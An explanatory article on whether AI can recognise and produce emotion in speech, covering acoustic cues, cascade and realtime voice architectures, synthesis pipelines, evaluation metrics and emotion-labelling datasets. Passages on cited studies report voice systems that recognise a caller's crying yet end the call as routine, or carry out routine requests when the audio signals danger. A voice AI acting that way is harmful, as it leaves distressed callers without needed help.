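# Can AI read emotion in a voice? The gap between producing emotional speech and recognising it

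## What it means to hear emotion in a voice

Speech carries information in its words and in the way a speaker says them. Someone can say "everything is fine" calmly or while crying, and a listener will usually draw opposite conclusions. A transcript leaves out the sobs, the unsteady pitch and the caught breath, so the two versions look identical.

Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, made two synthetic recordings of a caller apologising for ringing by accident and saying that everything is fine. The caller is calm in one and in tears in the other. All five people who listened to the tearful version heard distress. A language model given only the written words did not judge the speaker distressed in any of 20 attempts.

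Automatic speech recognition turns speech into a written transcript. Speech emotion recognition assigns an emotion, or a position on an emotional scale, to a recording of speech. Software can be nearly perfect at transcription and still fail to recognise emotion, because engineers grade a transcript by its words, and a transcript of the crying caller gets full marks if every word is correct. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, ran 2,610 lines of dialogue from the television series *Friends* through pipelines that transcribed each line and then had a language model choose among seven emotions. Accuracy was almost the same with a large transcription model (51.8%) as with one about a sixth of its size (51.3%).

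Billa also puts the loss into mathematical form. Let *A* be the audio, *T* the transcript and *Y* the correct answer. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *Y*) is the amount by which knowing the audio reduces uncertainty about the answer. The "acoustic surplus" is whatever the audio offers beyond the transcript:

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

The surplus is close to zero for answering a factual question or sorting news stories by topic, and Billa calls such tasks text-sufficient. Recognising emotion or sarcasm is text-insufficient. The two versions of "everything is fine" are an extreme case. Their transcripts are identical, so *I*(*T*; *Y*) is zero. If both versions are equally likely and the audio always distinguishes them, the surplus is one bit, which is all the information about *Y*.

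A matched-content test keeps the words fixed and changes only the delivery. Ordinary dialogue is a weaker test because people often name or imply their feelings in words. In Billa's comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that received the audio itself, scored 51.9% on the *Friends* lines, practically the same as the pipeline that worked from transcripts. That model is old by the standards of late 2026, but newer models could also get a respectable score on everyday dialogue from the words alone.

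### Prosody and its cues

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech. Vocal delivery is everything a voice adds to the words, including prosody, voice quality (breathy, tense, hoarse), crying, gasps and whispering. Emotion changes delivery partly through the body. *Unfolding and dynamics of affect bursts decoding in humans* sets out a theory that emotion alters muscle tension and bodily arousal, which affect the voice. Speakers also use conventional vocal patterns to make their feelings understood.

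Researchers usually link anger with a loud, high, fast voice and sadness with a quiet, low, slow one. Fear and joy tend to bring wider swings in pitch and a shift in spectral tilt, the balance between the voice's low and high frequencies. *The effects of vocal emotions and emotional context on the neural tracking* reviews these tendencies and notes that angry speakers sometimes slow down.

The Albanian speech dataset *AlbEmo*, in which speakers produced the same sentences in seven emotional styles, gives an idea of how much emotion changes a voice. One speaker took 4.8 seconds to say a sentence neutrally and 2.5 seconds to say it angrily. Across the dataset, sad clips were the longest, at 3.7 seconds on average, and fearful clips the shortest, at 2.8. Happy and fearful clips had the highest average pitch, angry and happy clips were the loudest, and sad clips had the lowest pitch and were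 the quietest.

Happiness shares its high pitch with fear and its loudness with anger. *Effects of mild-to-moderate sensorineural hearing loss and signal amplification* also describes surprise as loud and fairly high-pitched. A program that measures only pitch and loudness can identify a sad speaker, but it will have trouble telling whether an excited speaker is happy, angry or afraid. Pitch alone has misled people too. *Characteristics of vocal cues, facial action units, and emotions* cites one study in which a higher average pitch indicated negative emotion and others in which it indicated positive emotion.

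The cues also vary from one study to the next. In *On the Time Course of Vocal Emotion Recognition*, Pell and Kotz (2011) measured each recording at the point where listeners had recognised the emotion, instead of averaging over the whole sentence. Fearful speech stood out as very high-pitched and very fast. But sad speech had about the same moderate tempo as angry and happy speech, although other researchers associate sadness with a slow tempo. The meaning of a cue probably depends on which other cues accompany it, so a recogniser has to learn the combinations.

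### Categories and scales

A system that recognises emotion needs a vocabulary for its answers, usually a list of categories such as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. Categories match everyday words and make scoring easy, but they allow only one label for a speaker who is relieved yet still shaken, and they give mild irritation the same label as rage.

The main alternative is to rate the voice on scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to activated. Sadness is unpleasant and fairly calm, while joy is pleasant and activated. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and activated, so they sit close together on these two scales, even though a frightened caller and a furious one need very different replies.

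The vocal cues for anger, fear and joy overlap partly because all three involve high arousal. Loudness and pitch mostly follow arousal and are a much poorer guide to valence, so a system may correctly detect high arousal in a caller's voice and still mistake terror for excitement.

### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

Felt emotion is what the speaker feels, expressed emotion is what the voice displays, and perceived emotion is what a listener hears. A receptionist at the end of a bad day may feel miserable, sound cheerful, and strike one caller as friendly and another as insincere. In the recordings that Bartelds and colleagues used, software generated the crying, so nobody felt any distress, but the voice displayed it and every listener perceived it.

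A recording captures only the speaker's vocal expression, and researchers dispute how reliably expressions reveal feelings. When a developer says a product detects sadness, this usually means its output matches a label that came from listeners or from the instructions an actor received. Matching a label is a narrower achievement than knowing how the speaker feels, but it may be enough for some purposes, since a person who answers the phone has no direct access to the caller's feelings either.

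### Three kinds of system

Voice products use three main designs, and each can lose the vocal delivery at a different point.

A cascade is a pipeline that transcribes speech, passes the text to a language model and speaks the reply using text-to-speech, software that generates audio from written text. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Because only text passes from one component to the next, as *TASTE2* (2026) points out, emotion, prosody and speaking rate cannot influence the language model. The spoken reply can still be very expressive, so a cascade can answer a crying caller in a warm voice even when nothing in the transcript showed that the caller was crying.

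Developers have had good reasons to keep cascades. *AzeroS* (2026) compared them with models that process audio directly. Cascades beat most of the direct models on VoiceBench, a test of spoken questions and instructions, but the direct models did better on AIR-Bench, where access to emotion, tone and speaking style helps. In *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025), a simple transcribing pipeline performed about as well overall as two models that process speech directly, and fell significantly behind only on items that depended on stress and tone.

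In an audio language model, an encoder converts sound into a long series of numbers, which the language model processes together with its written instructions to produce text. If the product has to talk, developers can add text-to-speech, an arrangement that *FireRedChat* (2025) calls semi-cascaded. The language model doesn't rely on a transcript, but information about the speaker's delivery can still be lost or go unused. The encoder may discard vocal detail as it extracts the words, or the detail may reach the language model and have no effect on its answer.

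A realtime voice system takes in speech and responds with speech in a live exchange. Examples include OpenAI's GPT‑Live and Google's Gemini 4 Live. Gemini 4 Live launched on 2 December 2026 with more than 2,000 preset voices, according to TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026). OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani write in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026) that training a model to understand and generate speech directly lets it preserve details that transcription loses. But the system may not use those details. Bartelds and colleagues found realtime systems that correctly labelled a caller's crying when asked, yet still ended the call as routine.

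The newest realtime systems can also lose the speaker's tone when they hand work to another model. GPT‑Live conducts the conversation and can pass reasoning and tool use to a backend text model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Developers can let GPT‑Live give the backend the conversation's context, or they can choose "client delegation" and have their own application prepare it. In client delegation, the signal that starts the handover contains a timestamp and identifiers but no utterance, and OpenAI's documentation directs developers to work out the request from transcripts and the state of the application. If a bank built its phone service this way, the voice model would receive a customer's frightened voice, but the backend that decides on the transfer would receive only words. Unless the developer added a description of the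 tone, the service would have the same weakness as the older cascade.

### Counting the errors

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It means little without the chance level, the score that guessing would produce. Chance is 50% for a yes-or-no question with equal numbers of each case, and about 14% for seven equally common emotions. The score to beat is higher when some categories are more common than others. If half the clips in a test are neutral, a program can score 50% by answering "neutral" every time.

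Recall is the share of true cases that a system finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are right. For example, Bartelds and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, a realtime voice system from the Chinese company Alibaba. They presented the crying clip and the calm clip 20 times each, and asked each time whether the speaker sounded distressed.

| Clip | Answer: distressed | Answer: not distressed | Total |
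|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crying | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Calm | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The system detected the crying every time, so its recall was 100%. It labelled a clip "distressed" 35 times and was right 20 times, a precision of 57%. Overall, 25 of its 40 answers were correct, an accuracy of 62.5% against a chance level of 50%. The recall alone would make it look like an excellent detector. The same system did worse on fear. It labelled both the frightened clip and the calm clip frightened every time, so its recall was perfect but it could not tell them apart. Each figure comes from repeated runs on a single pair of clips, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the arithmetic than as a measure of the product.

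Precision also depends on how common the emotion is. Half the presentations in this test were of crying, but the share would be far smaller on most phone lines. If 10 callers in 1,000 were crying and the system kept the error rates in the table, it would flag all 10 and about 743 of the 990 calm callers. Roughly one flag in 75 would be correct.

Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If the system only asks "are you all right?", a false alarm causes a moment of awkwardness. If it blocks a payment or sends the police, a false alarm can do a calm caller serious harm. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested 28 voice systems on scenarios in which the sound of a call should change the decision. When the audio showed that protection was needed, the systems still carried out the routine request 41% of the time. On calls with nothing wrong, they over-reacted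 12% of the time. Over-reactions harm callers who did not need help, perhaps people whose ordinary voices are high and fast, while misses harm those who did.

By July 2026, more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation, by OpenAI's count. A misread tone may matter very little to someone practising a language or asking for a bedtime story, but it could matter much more when a dispatcher calls someone back. "Can AI read emotion in a voice?" therefore has no single answer. Each system should be judged by what people can trust it to do, for which speakers, and how much harm its mistakes could cause.

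## How emotional speech is synthesised and how convincing it is

Text-to-speech software has to choose a voice, pitch, pace and loudness that the text doesn't specify. For the sentence "There's someone at the door", these should be different for a bored speaker and a terrified one. Many current systems work in three stages. A language model turns the text into a series of sound codes called speech tokens, a flow-matching model turns the tokens into a spectrogram, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play.

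### From text to waveform

Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a system with this design in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*. A speech token is a number that stands for a short slice of sound. A separate program, the tokenizer, is trained to compress recordings into these tokens. The Qwen-Audio tokenizer measures the energy in 128 frequency bands 100 times a second and compresses these measurements into 12.5 tokens a second, so each token covers 80 milliseconds. It rounds each of ten internal values to one of three levels, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different tokens.

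One token can hold at most log₂ 59,049 ≈ 15.85 bits, so a second of speech comes to at most about 198 bits, compared with 384,000 for a second of 24 kHz audio with 16 bits per sample. Which information the tokens keep depends on how the tokenizer was trained. The tokenizer in CosyVoice 2, an earlier open model, learned by transcribing speech, and according to *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026), the system therefore adds the speaker's identity at the flow-matching stage. Xiang and colleagues trained their tokenizer on several tasks at once, including speech emotion recognition, so that the tokens would keep some of the emotion.

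Suppose a developer types the tag "[frightened]" before "There's someone at the door". The language model receives the tag and the words together. Its training data included recordings whose transcripts had such tags, so the tag changes which speech tokens are probable. The model outputs tokens one at a time, each depending on the text and the earlier tokens, until it outputs a stop token. It should produce no sound for the tag itself. The number of tokens determines how long the spoken sentence lasts. A calm two-second version needs 25 tokens, and a hurried, frightened 1.6-second version needs 20. *Word-Level Emotional Expression Control in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025) reports that in CosyVoice 2, the language model largely governs content, emotional expression and duration, while flow matching mainly governs the speaker's identity.

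The flow-matching model takes the tokens and produces a mel-spectrogram, a grid of the energy in each frequency band at each moment, with bands that roughly follow human hearing. It starts from random noise and changes the grid in small steps. If *x*ₜ is the grid at time *t*, which runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished), and *v* is the direction of change that the model computes, each step is:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + v(x_t, t)\,\Delta t$$

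The model computes *v* using a speaker embedding, which is a list of numbers summarising a person's voice, and often a reference recording. *TTSonic* (2026) describes placing the recording's spectrogram at the start of the grid as a fixed passage. The model fills in what follows, continuing the speech in the same voice, and the software then removes the fixed passage. Xiang and colleagues also feed the flow-matching model the language model's internal values instead of the tokens alone, because those values can carry details of prosody that the tokens, at 198 bits a second, cannot.

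The finished grid shows 1.6 seconds of speech, which should have a high, unsteady pitch. The vocoder converts the grid into a waveform. At *TTSonic*'s rate of 24,000 samples a second, the frightened sentence becomes 38,400 numbers.

The tag can fail if it changes the token probabilities too little, or if a calm reference recording pulls the voice back towards calm. Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* that token prediction is also the stage that most confuses emotion recognisers. Training may not correct the tag's failures. Xiang and colleagues refined their language model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the outputs that score best. Their basic score combined correct words, sensible length, variety, and natural rhythm and pauses. For flow matching they scored similarity to the speaker, intelligibility and sound quality.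 A sentence meant to sound frightened could come out calm and still do well on all of these. They also found that lowering the rate of wrong words further made the speech less natural and less expressive.

### Ways of asking for an emotion

A developer can request frightened speech by supplying a recording of a frightened person. CosyVoice 2 copies the voice and style of that recording together, so a developer who wants a particular person to sound frightened needs a recording of that person sounding frightened.

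Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A barrier or a booster?*, ran into this problem. They wanted emotional speech in the voice of someone their listeners knew, but that person could not act the emotions reliably. They had a broadcasting student perform them instead, and used voice conversion, which changes the speaker of an existing recording. They calculated the new pitch at each moment like this:

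$$F_t = c\,(F_s - \bar{F}_s) + \bar{F}_t$$

*F*ₛ is the student's pitch in the emotional recording, and the two barred terms are the student's and the familiar speaker's average neutral pitches. The factor *c* sets how much of the student's emotional change in pitch carries over to the converted voice. For example, a student might normally speak at 210 Hz and rise to 300 Hz in fear, while the familiar speaker normally speaks at 190 Hz. With *c* = 1 the converted voice rises to 280 Hz, with *c* = 0.5 it rises to 235 Hz, and with *c* = 0 it stays at 190 Hz.

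Written instructions are easier to use. *Gemini 3.8 TTS Playground* (Willison, 2026) shows a conversation made with Google's newest text-to-speech model in which each line has its own delivery style. One character is "excited and gossipy" and the other "calm and unimpressed". Instructions to Qwen-Audio can describe the speaker's role, emotion, speaking style, rate, timbre and accent.

An inline tag, such as the "[frightened]" above, sits at a particular point in the text, which helps when a speaker's mood changes halfway through a sentence. Qwen-Audio gained 86 tags for controlling words and phrases, including ones for laughter, breathing, coughing and sighing. Eleven v4, the latest model from the voice company ElevenLabs, accepts looser tags such as "[said angrily in French accent]".

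Developers can also use an emotion embedding, a list of numbers that represents an emotion and goes straight into the model. This avoids wording that could be misinterpreted. Developers can strengthen or blend emotions by changing the numbers, but only within the range that the model learned. Models that hold spoken conversations are harder to direct. Ge and colleagues needed several turns of conversation to get pronounced emotion from them.

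None of these methods guarantees a particular performance. For *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), researchers prepared calm and urgent versions of scam calls. The ElevenLabs and OpenAI voices they tried sounded natural but gave them only limited control over how intense the delivery was and where the pauses fell. This work predates Eleven v4, which its makers say follows tags more accurately than earlier models (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, *Eleven v4*, 2026).

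### What the tests measure

The cheapest tests use software instead of listeners. The software transcribes the synthetic speech and counts the wrong words, or compares the voice with the reference speaker's. On a standard English test, a transcription program got 1.54% of words wrong in Qwen-Audio's speech and 2.14% in recordings of people. However, speech can be easy to transcribe without expressing any emotion.

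Listeners traditionally rate the naturalness of each clip from 1 to 5, and the average is called the mean opinion score. Modern systems have saturated this scale, according to Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark*, so its listeners hear two clips of the same text and choose the more human one. A high score on either test doesn't show that the emotion is right, because a natural, pleasant voice could do well on naturalness even if it read a death notice cheerfully.

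Preference tests ask which of two clips is better overall. Statisticians turn the votes into Elo scores, the system that chess players use. On the conventional Elo scale, the probability that system A beats system B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where *R* is a system's score. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 20 points only about 53%. Listeners may choose a clip for its emotion, but also for a clear recording or an attractive voice.

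The most direct way to test whether a voice conveys an emotion is to ask listeners to name it. They usually hear a sentence with neutral words and choose from a short list of emotions. This doesn't test whether the emotion suits the situation, and it can favour overacting, because exaggerated fear is easier to identify than the controlled fear of someone trying not to be overheard. The short list also makes the task easier than in real life, where listeners have no set options to choose from.

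### Preference tests of the newest voices

Askable Labs (2026) compared synthetic speech with human recordings in a study called VOICE-H. Seventeen text-to-speech systems spoke the words of 100 emotional passages from real user interviews, such as stories of frustration or excitement. Raters made 15,217 comparisons in 901 sessions, and the human recordings ranked ninth out of 18. The top four systems beat them on overall preference, naturalness, accuracy, and how well the emotion and tone fitted the words.

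This is impressive, but the human recordings were at a disadvantage. Raters complained about crackle, echo, muffled sound and crying babies in the background, and human recordings lost 138 of the 180 comparisons in which raters criticised their quality. The interviewees were also describing past events, often in a matter-of-fact tone. Human recordings lost 69 of the 87 comparisons in which raters criticised the speaker's emotional delivery, sometimes because the speaker seemed to be reading aloud.

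So listeners sometimes preferred a synthetic performance that matched the words over the way a real person had said them. That is useful for audiobooks, but it is weaker evidence that the software can reproduce how upset people sound, since some of them sound flat.

The raters' reasons are more informative about emotion than the overall scores. In Askable Labs' analysis, emotion and tone accounted for 46% of the weight in raters' preferences, naturalness for 35% and accuracy for 19%. Flat delivery was the most common complaint about emotion (1,128 mentions), followed by the wrong emotion (500) and too much emotion (452).

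Eleven v4 came first in English and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS second, both released in late September 2026. Staniszewski and Dabkowski say that about 75% of listeners preferred Eleven v4 to competing models in blind tests, with results between 65% and 81%. In VOICE-H, Eleven v4 led Gemini by only 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −24 to 32 after allowing for differences between raters, so the two were practically tied. The company's figure may be higher because it tested against weaker rivals or used different prompts.

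Eleven v4 is more likely to err by overacting than by sounding flat. In raters' comments on its 420 losses, 34 described it as dramatic or over the top and 6 as flat. For Gemini's 466 losses, there were 13 comments of each kind.

*Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026) calls Google's new models the company's "most expressive audio models yet". According to *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* (Keverenge, 2026), users can control accent, pacing, emotion and dialogue between two speakers, and can copy a voice, with permission, from a 30-second sample. Timing seems to be a weakness. In VOICE-H's English comparisons, raters criticised Gemini's hesitations 40 times and Eleven v4's 14 times, over nearly the same number of appearances.

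Results in English may not carry over to other languages. Qwen Audio 3.1 Flash, a newer relative of the system described above, ranked fifth of 17 systems in English but twelfth of 14 in French. Other projects have gathered many more judgements. *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, for example, includes 785,000 human ratings of text-to-speech.

### Whether listeners recognise the intended emotion

Xu and colleagues asked 17 Mandarin speakers to identify happiness, anger, fear or sadness in sentences with neutral words, such as "A plane flying in the sky". The listeners heard a broadcasting student's recordings and AI versions made from them by voice conversion. The odds of a correct answer were 7.7 times as high with the human voice for happiness, 2.4 times as high for anger and 1.9 times as high for sadness. Listeners also took longer to identify these three emotions in the AI versions.

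For fear, the odds were 1.5 times as high with the human voice, a difference that could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that people detect threats so readily that distortion barely interferes. But with only 17 listeners, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

Listeners identified one emotion, happiness, more accurately when the AI voice belonged to someone they knew. But they were slower to respond to fear in the familiar voice than in a stranger's, perhaps because fear sounded eerie in an artificial version of a voice they knew.

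This experiment is probably better evidence of how voice conversion damages an existing performance than of how well the best text-to-speech conveys emotion. Voice conversion starts with a human actor's timing and pitch, which Eleven v4 or Gemini must create from text. The researchers also used an open-source conversion program that they had adapted from one for singing. However, two phonetics experts had already removed the poor AI clips, with a third to settle disagreements, so the listeners never heard the worst failures.

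Such filtering is common, and it makes synthetic emotion look more dependable than it is. Ge and colleagues found that people could hear no distinct emotion in speech from most systems. They chose the most expressive open models they could find, including CosyVoice 2, and still needed four annotators to discard clips that missed the target emotion. The newest commercial voices are better, and five listeners confirmed that the distressed and frightened callers synthesised by Bartelds and colleagues sounded as intended. But a phone service that generates replies during a call usually can't reject failed clips before using them, as a researcher can.

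Automatic checking is not yet a good substitute for human listeners. For his benchmark of synthetic calls, Mangla used a Gemini model to judge whether clips contained the intended cue, and it agreed with people on only a third of the 61 clips both judged. People chose the intended cue in 78% of 143 judgements, compared with the 26% expected from guessing. The benchmark also includes cues such as background noises and second voices, so these results cover more than emotion.

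Mangla recorded 49 versions himself, mostly of deliveries that synthesis renders poorly: sarcasm, whispered duress and slurred speech. Each goes against something that text-to-speech normally does well. Sarcasm needs a tone that contradicts the words, but the text a system reads usually suggests a sincere delivery. A whisper has almost no pitch, which removes one of the main carriers of emotion. Slurring makes words harder to transcribe, which developers train their systems to avoid. These explanations are plausible but unproven. The gap matters because a drunk, drugged or threatened caller may whisper or slur their words.

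### Choosing a tone from the words

A developer can set the tone of synthesised speech with a tag such as "[frightened]", but a system that writes its own replies also has to choose their tone. The obvious approach is to infer it from the text. Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens (2026) tested how well this works in *The Correlation Between Emotion in Text and Speech Segments is Limited*, using scales for valence, arousal and dominance (which runs from weak to strong).

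Eight language models read passages from podcasts, audiobooks and TED talks and estimated where each passage fell on the scales. Separately, software estimated the emotion from the recorded voice. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the two sets of estimates, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no linear relation. The table gives the best result from any of the eight language models, measured against the main audio model's estimates.

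| Type of speech | Passages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Podcasts | 162 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Audiobooks | 115 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| TED talks | 148 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Only valence is strongly related to the text. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line relation accounts for, so for podcasts the text accounted for about 40% of the variation in valence and 15% in arousal. A reader can often tell from the words whether a speaker sounds pleased or displeased, but learns little about how worked up the speaker is.

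The language models could judge emotion from text. On 120 written descriptions of emotional situations, the best of them reached correlations with human ratings of 0.97 for valence and 0.93 for arousal. The pattern did not depend on the audio software either. When Lindevelt and colleagues compared the podcast texts with ratings from people who had heard the recordings, the best correlations were about 0.60 for valence and 0.31 for arousal. Those people also heard the words, which may explain some of the agreement on valence.

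More text didn't reliably help. When Llama 3.3, one of the two largest models, also read the text that came before an audiobook passage, its correlation for arousal rose from 0.33 to 0.42, but its correlation for valence fell from 0.78 to 0.70. Both correlations fell when it was given the surrounding sentences from a TED talk.

All the speech in the study was in English, and most of it came from people telling a story or giving a talk, so the results may differ for conversation. For audiobooks and TED talks, the measure of vocal emotion was a prediction from software trained on podcasts. Newer language models might make better guesses, but no model can recover a difference in delivery that the text doesn't reflect at all.

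In their launch post for Eleven v4, Staniszewski and Dabkowski give the example of a doctor who might say "I need you to stay calm" gently to a frightened patient, and a soldier in a game who might shout it to his squad. Knowing who is speaking to whom would be enough to choose the right delivery in that example, but in a phone call the right intensity may depend on how the other person sounds. If the caller says "I've lost my card" in a panic, the reply should probably be slower and steadier than if the caller is mildly annoyed. A cascade loses that difference when it transcribes the caller's speech, so the wording of its reply may be sympathetic while the delivery is far too brisk.

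## Who decides which emotion a recording contains

To test whether a phone service detects panic in callers' voices, somebody first has to decide which callers sound panicked. No instrument measures this, so researchers label recordings using the instructions given to actors, the votes of listeners or, less often, the speakers' own reports. The same recording can get different labels depending on the source.

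### Three labels for one clip

Suppose a director asks an actor to say "You didn't call" in a frightened voice. Of the five people who listen to the recording, three hear sadness and two hear fear. The actor says afterwards that she mostly felt bored. The clip would be labelled fear in a dataset that uses the director's instructions, sadness in one that uses listeners' votes, and boredom in one that uses speakers' own reports.

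Nobody has made a mistake, because each label records something different. The instruction records the emotion the actor meant to express, the votes record the emotion the listeners perceived, and her report records the emotion she felt. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between such labels a problem of "label authority". Better agreement among listeners wouldn't solve it, because even if all five had heard sadness, the director would still have asked for fear.

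Telling actors which emotion to perform is easy, and it lets researchers collect equal numbers of clips for each emotion. Emozionalmente, the Italian dataset that Giordano and colleagues studied, has 986 acted clips for each of seven categories. This kind of label exists only for performances, because nobody tells a real caller which emotion to express. Listeners can label any recording, but their answers depend on the options they are given and on the clips they heard just before. Only the speakers know directly how they felt, and they may not remember it accurately or want to share it.

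### How well people do from the voice alone

When an actor has followed an instruction, researchers can count how often listeners name the intended emotion. Juslin and Laukka (2003), in *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance*, pooled 39 studies of speech that did this. The studies gave listeners different numbers of emotions to choose from, so Juslin and Laukka converted the scores to an index called pi. If *P* is the share of correct answers and *k* is the number of options,

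$$\pi = \frac{P(k-1)}{1 + P(k-2)}$$

Guessing scores 0.5 on average and perfect accuracy scores 1, however many emotions listeners choose from. Listeners from the speaker's own culture averaged 0.90, equivalent to about 70% correct with five options. Listeners from another culture averaged 0.84, or about 57%.

Results vary a good deal between datasets. Cao, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*, recruited 2,443 people to judge the dataset's acted clips. Each person judged 30 clips by sound alone, 30 by picture alone and 30 with both. Participants named the intended emotion 41% of the time from the voice alone and 64% of the time when they could also see the face.

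| Judgements from the voice alone | Options | Chance | Correct | Pi |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Juslin and Laukka, same culture | 5 (equivalent) | 20% | about 70% | 0.90 |
| Juslin and Laukka, different culture | 5 (equivalent) | 20% | about 57% | 0.84 |
| Emozionalmente, single listeners | 7 | 14% | 66% | 0.92 |
| CREMA-D, single listeners | 6 | 17% | 41% | 0.78 |

All of these scores are far above chance, but pi can make listeners seem more accurate than they were. The Italian listeners had a pi of 0.92, yet they missed the intended emotion a third of the time.

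Part of the variation probably comes from the actors. Juslin and Laukka note that speakers differ widely in how well they can portray an emotion. Some researchers also discard weak performances before the test, and in most of the studies it is unclear how much they discarded.

Listeners recognised anger and sadness best, with a pi of 0.93 for each within a culture and 0.91 across cultures. For happiness, pi fell from 0.87 to 0.74. The cross-cultural figures came from only seven studies, but Laukka and Elfenbein's *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* later combined 37 studies, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. It also found that people could recognise a wide variety of emotions across cultures, and did better with voices from their own group.

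Most of this evidence comes from acted speech. Of the 104 speech studies that Juslin and Laukka reviewed, 87% used portrayals and only 12% used natural speech, mainly recordings of frightened people in aviation accidents. Worry in an ordinary caller's voice is probably much harder to hear than the fear in those recordings.

### Agreement about natural speech

Natural speech comes with no instruction, so researchers can't count correct answers in the same way. They usually measure how far listeners agree with one another. If *P*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *P*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, the statistic kappa is

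$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

*The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (2025) describes one of the largest collections of natural emotional speech, with 267,905 short clips from podcasts. At least five people labelled each clip, choosing one main emotion from eight categories or writing in their own. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.411 (kappa). If chance agreement were 20%, for example, two listeners would have chosen the same emotion about 53% of the time.

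Agreement on everyday speech is probably lower. Most conversation is fairly neutral, so the MSP-Podcast team used software to find clips likely to be emotional. They skipped this step for a test set of 14,822 clips, where kappa was only 0.294. Even in those clips, the speakers knew they had an audience. *Switchboard-Affect*, which adds listeners' labels to recorded phone conversations, warns that podcast speakers may exaggerate or otherwise alter their emotional expression.

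The team also tried to raise agreement. Some online workers, apparently including bots, had labelled every clip in a batch "happy". The team removed 430 workers whose labels agreed poorly with other people's, and moved the job to students who had passed a screening test. The students received weekly reports on how well they agreed with their colleagues, and those whose agreement was too low had to retrain. This is sensible quality control, but it may also have taught the students to hear emotions in the same way, so people without such training might agree less. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports a kappa of only 0.23 for an earlier release.

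Some clips are much clearer than others, so careless labelling doesn't explain all the disagreement. In Emozionalmente, all five listeners chose the same emotion for 1,792 of the 6,902 clips, or 26%, and it was always the one the actor intended. If all the clips were equally hard and each listener had an independent 66.4% chance of being right, all five would have been right on only 0.664⁵ ≈ 13% of clips.

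Listeners most often confused fear with sadness, joy with surprise, and disgust with sadness. Agreement barely rose when Giordano and colleagues excluded the ratings that listeners had flagged for low audio quality, so poor recordings weren't the main cause of these errors.

### What a vote discards

Most datasets reduce the votes to a single label. A majority rule requires an emotion to get more than half the votes, while a plurality rule requires only that it get more votes than any other emotion. "You didn't call" counts as sad under both rules, by three votes to two. If one of the three listeners who chose sadness had chosen anger instead, sadness and fear would have tied at two votes each, and neither rule would have produced a label.

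Voting removes some individual errors. In Emozionalmente, individual listeners matched the actor's instruction 66.4% of the time, while the most popular choice among five listeners matched it for 79.1% of clips. But the winning label doesn't show how close the vote was, so a clip decided three to two looks the same as a unanimous one. When the winning emotion in Emozionalmente had only two of the five votes, it matched the instruction less than half the time.

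Ties are another problem. In MSP-Podcast, 48,180 clips, or 18%, are labelled "no agreement". Researchers can drop these clips or break the tie by an arbitrary rule. For instance, Giordano and colleagues chose whichever tied emotion came first in their list of categories.

Chou (2025) argues in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* that researchers shouldn't remove ambiguous clips or minority votes when they test a system. A phone service can't refuse calls from people whose emotions are hard to name, so a test made up of clear cases will probably overstate how well the system works. Chou proposes an "all-inclusive rule" that keeps all the clips and ratings. On four English datasets, systems trained this way did better than those trained on majority or plurality labels.

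### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest alternative to a single label is a label distribution, the share of votes that each emotion received. If *n*₍c₎ of *N* listeners choose emotion *c*, its share is

$$p_c = \frac{n_c}{N}$$

"You didn't call" becomes 0.6 sadness and 0.4 fear. A researcher can then compare the distribution with a system's probabilities, *q*₍c₎, using the Brier score:

$$B = \sum_c (q_c - p_c)^2$$

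A lower score is better. A system that gives sadness 100% scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32, and one that gives fear 100% scores 0.72. A system that gives sadness 55% and fear 45% scores 0.005, because this nearly matches the listeners' 60/40 split. If the recording were labelled only as sadness, a system would lose as much for answering "fear", which two listeners heard, as for answering "joy", which nobody heard.

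Giordano and colleagues found that training on distributions of listeners' votes made little difference to which emotion their models ranked first, but brought the models' probabilities closer to those votes, especially for ambiguous clips. This could help a phone service, which might ask the caller a question when fear and sadness are almost equally likely. *AmbER²* (2026) suggests that a single label is enough for clear clips, but that ambiguous ones need the full distribution.

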